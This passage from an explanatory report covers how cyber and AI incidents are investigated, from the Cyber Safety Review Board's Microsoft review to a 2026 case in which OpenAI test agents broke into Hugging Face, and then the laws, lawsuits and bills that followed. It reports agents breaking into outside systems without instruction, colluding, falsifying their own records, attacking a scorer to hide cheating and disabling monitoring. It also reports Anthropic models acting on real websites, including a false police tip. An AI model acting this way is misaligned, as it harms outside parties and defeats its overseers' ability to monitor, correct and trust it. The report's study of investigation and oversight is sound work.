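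The review also revived the argument over SolarWinds. ProPublica had reported that Microsoft knew about the flaw used in that attack and failed to fix it. Wyden said "real oversight" might have prevented the 2023 intrusion, while DHS replied that the two incidents were quite different. The 2016 key was still valid in 2022, so a SolarWinds review could have led Microsoft to retire it in time, but only if the board had looked well beyond the flaw the Russians used and examined how Microsoft managed its keys.

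### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft made its most urgent repairs long before the board reported. By early July 2023 it had disabled the stolen key, fixed the flaw that let consumer keys open business accounts, and replaced other signing keys. In November it announced a broader security programme, the Secure Future Initiative.

The board wanted Microsoft's leaders to publish a plan for security reform with deadlines, and to consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially. It also told all cloud companies to provide security logs at no extra charge, as Microsoft had recently begun to do. Microsoft said it would carry out all the recommendations, and its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that security was now the company's top priority. Joyce (2024), who had been a member of the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* days after the report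 came out that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its basic security.

These statements show that Microsoft took the criticism seriously, but they don't show how much safer its systems became. The board had recommended that CISA check every year which protections the major cloud companies were using and publish the results. The board itself could not follow up for long, because nine months after the report it had no members.

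### Conflicts of interest and the choice of cases

Smith told the House committee that it was a mistake to let a company's competitors sit on the board reviewing it. Heather Adkins, a Google executive, was the board's deputy chair for part of this period. She and two other private-sector members withdrew from the Microsoft review, as did three federal officials, whose agencies sent two replacements. The withdrawals dealt with the most obvious conflicts but gave federal officials a larger share of the remaining votes. That strengthened Wyden's objection, since the government was a victim of the intrusion and a major Microsoft customer.

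Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, made the most detailed criticism in a letter to DHS, published in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board’s Efficacy* (2025). He argued that part-time members could not fully set aside their employers' interests, and that technology executives might flatter CISA's director to win a seat from which they could investigate competitors. Companies might then refuse to share information. He also said the board had no visible process for choosing cases, and wanted DHS to publish criteria. The board had argued in 2022 that officials should keep their discretion, because strict criteria might not fit the next serious incident. The SolarWinds decision shows the risk of that discretion, since the officials who chose the cases worked for the government, and a review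 might expose the government's own failures.

Wyden and Garbarino both thought the board lacked independence, but Garbarino opposed giving it subpoena power until DHS had dealt with the conflicts of interest. Without that power, however, the board needed the goodwill of the companies it might criticise.

Silvers defended the use of volunteers. He said a professional agency would be "exceedingly expensive", take many years to build, and draw scarce experts away from other government work. He added that people who still worked in the industry had up-to-date knowledge. Herr (2024), testifying to the Senate, called the board an early version and pointed out that the NTSB had taken decades to reach its present form.

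The results partly support Silvers. The board got useful answers in its first review, when few companies had much to lose, and in its third, when Microsoft did. But Microsoft sold to the federal government and would have looked bad if it had refused to explain how hackers read a cabinet secretary's email. Smith warned that other companies might be less cooperative.

### The dismissal

The next review could have tested that warning. In late 2024 the board began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The hackers had also targeted the communications of people connected to Donald Trump and JD Vance.

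On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025) quotes his memo, which cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that the order also covered the department's AI Safety and Security Board. Representative Mark Green, then chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said new leaders should be free to appoint their own members or decide whether the Cyber Safety Review Board was the best way to examine intrusions. His argument would justify replacing the members, but DHS also stopped an investigation before anyone could take it over, which his argument does not justify.

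A law would have protected the board better, though not completely. Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board after two years, but he had to put his plan before Congress first.

In February 2025 Troy Edgar, the nominee for deputy homeland security secretary, said the board would return "at the right time", MeriTalk reported. That May, four Democratic senators urged DHS to restore the board, writing that the dismissals had "effectively terminated" the Salt Typhoon review (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). By late November 2026 DHS had not announced new members, and the two bills to create a successor were in committee.

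That month's outages at Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency renewed interest in the board. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, called it "imperfect" but wanted a similar body to find out whether the failures were connected. Microsoft wrote its own report, and the FAA was investigating alongside the contractor that had been installing a new router, according to Hanson. The board's charter would have allowed it to examine such outages, because a significant cyber incident is officially defined by its harm and does not require an attacker. But the board had never reviewed an accidental outage, and it could not have started a review without an assignment from the administration.

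## How the 2026 AI agent break-ins were investigated

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. Hundreds of the agents went outside the tests and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research network. Nobody had told them to do either. Other developers, including Anthropic, then disclosed similar events. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the break-in as a "warning shot", a term for a limited AI incident that reveals a danger before it causes irreversible harm.

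With the Cyber Safety Review Board empty, OpenAI investigated itself and invited METR and Redwood Research to examine part of what had happened.

### Missed signals and late disclosure

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging unapproved messages and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test of the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the employees on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

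On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of an internal system. They replaced the system, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not know what the agents' messages meant, although another team had seen some of them six weeks earlier. These events were precursors of the break-in. As with the warnings after Davis-Besse, the information did not reach the people who needed it.

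The main attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

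In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described itself as Hugging Face's partner in responding to the incident. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Other AI executives pressed for details. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

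Hugging Face published its technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI did. Forlini found it more specific than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from the company's systems.

### OpenAI's report on itself

OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August. The board-level Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings. The report covers events from May to July, so it is the fullest account of the incident.

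OpenAI found that impossible tasks had contributed to the agents' behaviour. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents with large computing budgets kept trying for days, and some took greater risks as they went on.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring before looking back at the records.

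The company promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule guards against delays like the one that kept the 737 MAX flying.

Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI had also not finished reviewing why the early signals did not lead to a faster response. An accident investigator would want to know that before judging whether the new rules would work.

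### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their terms and findings.

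OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators saw were from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed. The investigators could not examine:

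- the agents' earlier misconduct in training, or their later break-in to OpenAI's own network
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or might have been worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced it
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies were adequate

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and then about 200 more. After the first visit, the investigators told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know what was missing. On the second visit, they picked messages at random and checked whether the transcripts included the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

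It then supplied a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators checked again and matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the files. If the files had included the agents behind only 95% of the messages, the investigators would have had about a 4% chance of matching 99 or more. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that the files contained a little over 90% of the activity.

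During the third visit, the investigators learned from the extra files that agents had falsified parts of their own records. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always as small tests that were easy to spot. A report based only on the first set of files might have missed it.

In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to get test solutions, but METR found that they could already produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. In August, OpenAI still called the search for solutions a main cause but also described the agents' efforts to get past the scorer.

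Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, far more than three people could read. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. Its summaries often described the agents too favorably, and one did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. METR found no evidence that the model had lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Checking some of the work with an unrelated model would have reduced this risk.

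### How it differed from an air-crash inquiry

| | NTSB inquiry into an air crash | METR and Redwood inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | The NTSB, under federal law | OpenAI, which also set the dates |
| Access to evidence | The board can issue subpoenas | The investigators could only ask |
| Preservation of evidence | The operator must preserve it until the board takes custody | OpenAI kept custody throughout |
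| Control over publication | The board publishes its findings and a public file of evidence | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Follow-up | The board makes recommendations and tracks the responses | Remedies were out of scope |

The most unusual problem was preserving the evidence. OpenAI wrote that it had kept the storage from the system it took offline on 5 July. But the investigators saw only one transcript from before that system was replaced, and none of the messages that agents had exchanged in the ten days before the replacement. OpenAI copied the later messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out, a problem that crash investigators rarely face with flight recorders.

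OpenAI also encrypted the model behind most of the attack and barred its own researchers from accessing it. This kept a dangerous model out of use but prevented the investigators from testing it.

The investigators' private version had more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 word for word in the published version. They paraphrased some of the others and stated that, apart from the gaps they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

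The report was under pressure both from redaction and from METR's worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR acknowledged that this worry had affected its judgement in drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions. It had announced about $71 million in funding commitments that August, so it depended on AI companies more for access than for money. The NTSB, by contrast, does not need Boeing's goodwill to investigate a crash involving one of its aircraft.

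On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. One METR employee and one Redwood employee had found several new weaknesses. The test helped fill a gap in the August inquiry, but OpenAI could have refused to allow it.

### Good precedent or bad terms

METR wrote that the inquiry "sets an excellent precedent" for investigating AI misconduct. OpenAI brought in outsiders during its own investigation, shared unredacted transcripts, and let nine researchers answer questions in some depth. It had planned only a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back when they reported that their data was incomplete.

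Critics objected that the team was too small and the investigation's scope too narrow. The agents had taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's network, but the investigators could not examine how that happened or what the agents did there. Some critics also did not consider the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. They argued that OpenAI got credit for accepting scrutiny while restricting it, and some wanted a law to compel access after serious incidents.

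The inquiry was valuable because it corrected OpenAI's explanation and showed that the first set of files was badly incomplete. But the critics were right about its terms, which excluded several questions on which OpenAI had the most to lose, such as whether its safeguards had been adequate and whether its remedies would work. The Cyber Safety Review Board also lacked subpoena power but still judged Microsoft's whole security culture.

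### What a full investigation would need

METR had published its own standard for such inquiries on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. METR wanted companies to record incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for that report.

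METR thought investigators should establish what the agents did, how their reasoning changed, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then trace the behaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the company's remedies would address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access this would require. The August inquiry got only some of it:

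- **Running the models involved**, to see whether they behave the same way in similar situations. The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model that drove the attack.
- **Complete transcripts, or the original test environments.** They eventually got most of the relevant transcripts for one week.
- **Interviews with staff.** They spoke to nine researchers.
- **Searches of the training data**, to find out how often similar incidents had happened during training. Training was out of scope.
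- **Ablation tests**, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR considered these helpful for the most thorough investigations, but they were not part of this one.

METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepted that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The August inquiry was a first stage by that standard.

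AI investigators could have an advantage over aviation investigators because they can come close to repeating an incident many times, changing one condition each time. They would need secure facilities, because the model might attack real systems again. Companies would also have to show outsiders their training data and methods, which are among their most valuable secrets. Retraining a large model without some of its data (ablation) can be very expensive, so investigators would probably have to reserve it for the worst incidents or use smaller models.

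### Anthropic's reviews and the resident evaluators

Anthropic also investigated four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to conceal what they did. The assessment was frank, but Anthropic was judging models it had trained and tests it was responsible for.

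A second review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covered actions models took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. After the review, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When a company investigates itself, the people affected outside it may have to wait for the company to notice the problem and tell them.

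In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic socially, and had no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a building with some of them. The comparison with banking is weak on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

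Anthropic announced on 15 October that the arrangement had begun (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their publications, but it can require some redactions. Anthropic said it wanted outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does, without publishing information that could help attackers or competitors.

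Unlike investigators who arrive after an incident, resident evaluators can learn how a company works before anything goes wrong, and they may notice a precursor that its own staff have dismissed. The NRC stations inspectors at reactors for similar reasons.

Anthropic soon used its right to redact. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing but had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, as the public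 does with INPO's plant ratings.

OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

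On 9 October 2026, about six weeks after the Hugging Face reports came out, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

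The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job and that the company objected to how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what OpenAI's rules allowed. OpenAI has good reason to protect some information. A developer that could not enforce confidentiality would probably admit fewer investigators, and METR itself accepts limits on what it may publish.

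But investigators also need employees to speak openly. In August, METR relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had selected the transcripts and what might be missing. An employee who is unsure which answers could get them fired will probably say less, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss these three. Before deciding whether to report a mistake, American pilots can read the conditions under which the FAA will waive a penalty.

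## What governments did after the 2026 break-ins

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law requiring developers to report serious AI incidents. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that would take effect in 2027, and the European Union was about to gain the power to enforce its AI Act against the largest developers. The next five months are a natural test of whether an AI incident leads governments to build institutions, though a mild one, because the agents injured nobody and did little financial damage.

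### Four reporting laws

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Essentially the same | Essentially the same | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
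| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | State authorities | State authorities | European AI Office |
| Duty to investigate or keep evidence | None | None | None, but yearly outside audits | Developers must document incidents and possible remedies |

LaRoche pointed out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the three state laws require a report but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. An airline must preserve the wreckage of a crash until the NTSB takes custody of it, but under SB 53 alone, a developer could report an incident and then delete the logs.

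The report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved a model in internal use, and a "short and plain" description. The Office of Emergency Services can't require a technical investigation or a follow-up report, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and related papers from LawAI, a legal research institute. The public sees only a yearly summary. Months before the break-in, Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objected that SB 53 makes companies describe their precautions but not prove that they work, and concluded, "It would not have prevented Chernobyl."

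Illinois went somewhat further. A law the governor signed on 6 July requires independent auditors to check every year whether leading developers follow their own safety plans. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar clause but dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry strongly influenced. The Illinois audits could reveal weak safeguards before an incident, but they are no substitute for investigating one.

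### Why California's law did not apply

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. SB 53 has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
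- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophe kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The first three did not apply because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth was harder to rule out. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined it within days of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. But the public did not yet know whether the agents had hidden anything from OpenAI, and it was even harder to argue that a break-in with limited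 damage showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The evidence of deception became much stronger on 26 August, when METR reported that some agents had falsified their own records and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to hide their cheating. Snow had spoken 16 days earlier, and his office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the fourth category. The law is circular here, as Arnold and Llerena argue, because a developer may need a full investigation to decide whether it has to report, while governments want reports partly to learn what to investigate.

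The law also covers only "frontier models", those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. LawAI found no public data showing whether the internal model behind most of the attack exceeded that threshold.

Legislators had deliberately made the definition this narrow. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded amendments that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after eight members of Congress from California told him that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical".

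State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now says that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Nobody can check this, because the state never applied that bill to a real case. Two of the eight members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing the bill, though Khanna still thought the federal government should regulate AI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

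Newsom's office replied that the state had designed SB 53 to adapt as threats changed. In Executive Order N-9-26, Newsom directed state agencies to recommend amendments, including a new definition that would cover a loss of control like the one at OpenAI. The legislature would still have to adopt the amendments.

### What OpenAI told the European Union

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It is unclear whether the act required this report. The reporting requirement covers only harm that has already happened. LawAI considers serious harm to property the only category that could plausibly apply, but the act seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding.

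A second uncertainty was whether the act applied, because it generally covers only models on the European market. OpenAI never meant to release the internal model behind most of the attack. It did release GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the attacking agents, on 9 July, two days before the main attack began. OpenAI's duty to report may therefore have depended on when it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

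In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI found that OpenAI had not reported this to the AI Office. OpenAI did report that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI delayed it.

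The AI Office has much stronger powers than California's Office of Emergency Services. Since 2 August it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, although The Next Web reported that the unit had only 36 people. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the office judged OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

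The Commission still depends heavily on the companies' own accounts, as the IAEA's advisers depended on Soviet officials after Chernobyl. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation. But the AI Office can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and the Soviet Union faced no such penalty. The EU had adopted these powers in 2024, so it could start asking questions without first passing a law.

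### Australia and Canada

Governments outside the EU had fewer means of responding. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

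Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and EU officials have raised AI rules at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. As of late November, the board was still a proposal. Governments moved faster after Chernobyl, but fallout had already crossed much of Europe, and they had existing guidelines to build on.

### Bills in Congress

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its agents were responsible, members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited the break-in, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

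The other was the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They had been working on it for weeks before the break-in. Its main provisions are:

- A developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model, even if it caused no harm.
- The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last 45 days.
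- Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day.
- Federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports would replace the states' rules on the same subjects.

The reporting duty would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill requires little detail in a report and gives officials no power to subpoena a developer's records afterwards. So the Commerce Department might learn of a break-in within three days but have to rely on the company to explain it.

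Support for legislation grew in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that the companies' products could threaten human survival. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. The senators wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

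House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act before a recess that lasted until after the November elections. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and said China would do nothing to hold AI back.

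Competition with China is a serious argument against rules that would delay new models. It is a weaker argument against requiring incident reports, which Arnold and Llerena describe as basic and cheap. But the bills before Congress also included shutdown powers and government assessments, which could slow developers down.

On 29 September opponents in the Senate blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to create an AI Safety Board.

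### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The same day, the White House released a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, committing to four layers of controls and audits. These commitments were public but not legally binding.

In early October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on real government websites, the task force said developers must disclose such incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. It is unclear what law would allow the government to penalize a developer that refused. As late as 30 November, Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report a break-in by their own agents.

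At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published their guidance on incident readiness. As Hoefer describes it, the guidance asks developers for much of what the state laws omit:

- Preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to tamper with.
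- Reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause.
- Write a report on the lessons.
- Strengthen controls before restarting the system.

It also created channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. A developer that followed all of the guidance would give investigators far better evidence than SB 53 requires, but following it is voluntary.

California could give federal guidance some legal weight by accepting it in place of the state's own reporting rules. SB 53 allows this if the guidance document meets certain conditions, including standards at least roughly as strict as the state's (California Legislature).

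### California's lawsuit and what it could reveal

State attorneys general acted faster than legislators because they could use existing laws. In early August, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI telling it to preserve all material about the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). They also demanded that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it met their conditions. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection law.

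On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco, alleging that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community at large. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

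OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards.

The lawsuit could help outsiders learn more, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. California's lawyers can now ask about subjects that were off limits to METR, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and about what employees knew in May and June. They can also ask for the agents' early messages, which METR never saw. The public might never see the answers if the two sides settle before a trial or the judge seals the evidence.

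But the lawsuit may also make companies less willing to publish what they find. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its research on why more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers for other companies could reasonably advise them to publish less. That would also be risky, though, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency too.

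AI developers have no legal protection as strong as the 1934 law that keeps air-crash findings out of lawsuits for damages. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but that statement does not keep a report out of court. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but the attorney general who enforces SB 53 may also handle the reports.

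In a memo on 3 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to ask whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed an AI system to do and what it did. The memo creates no new legal duty, as Robinson (2026) notes in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. It may still lead companies to keep more logs, because missing records could count against them in a criminal investigation. Prosecutors would have trouble charging anyone over the break-ins, since the main federal hacking law requires intentional access and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

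Legal pressure could therefore improve the raw evidence but make companies' written analysis less frank. Investigators can work around a cautious report, but only if they get access to complete logs.

### What had changed by December

| Status in early December 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Binding, but adopted before the break-in | SB 53; the EU AI Act; the RAISE Act and SB 315 from the start of 2027 |
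| Binding and new | Newsom's order to state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53 |
| Voluntary, or without a clear legal basis | The White House accord; the federal guidance; the Super Intelligence Force's reporting process |
| Undecided | California's lawsuit; Alabama's investigation; the AI Office's investigation; Canada's proposed board |
| Introduced but not law | The FRONTIER Act; the shutdown bill; the Hawley–Blumenthal bill; the bills to replace the Cyber Safety Review Board |
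| Blocked | Warner's AI Safety Board |

The federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys that Uuk cites. Their leaders will decide which bills reach a vote in the new Congress, but Trump can veto anything it passes.

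## Proposals for an AI investigation board and an AI safety regulator

American AI developers still largely decide what to disclose about their incidents and how soon, as Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November 2026. Researchers and legislators have proposed changing this through an accident board, a licensing agency, inspection by other developers, or compulsory insurance. Each proposal copies something that has worked in aviation or nuclear power, but must be adapted to features of AI that those industries never faced.

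### A board with subpoena power

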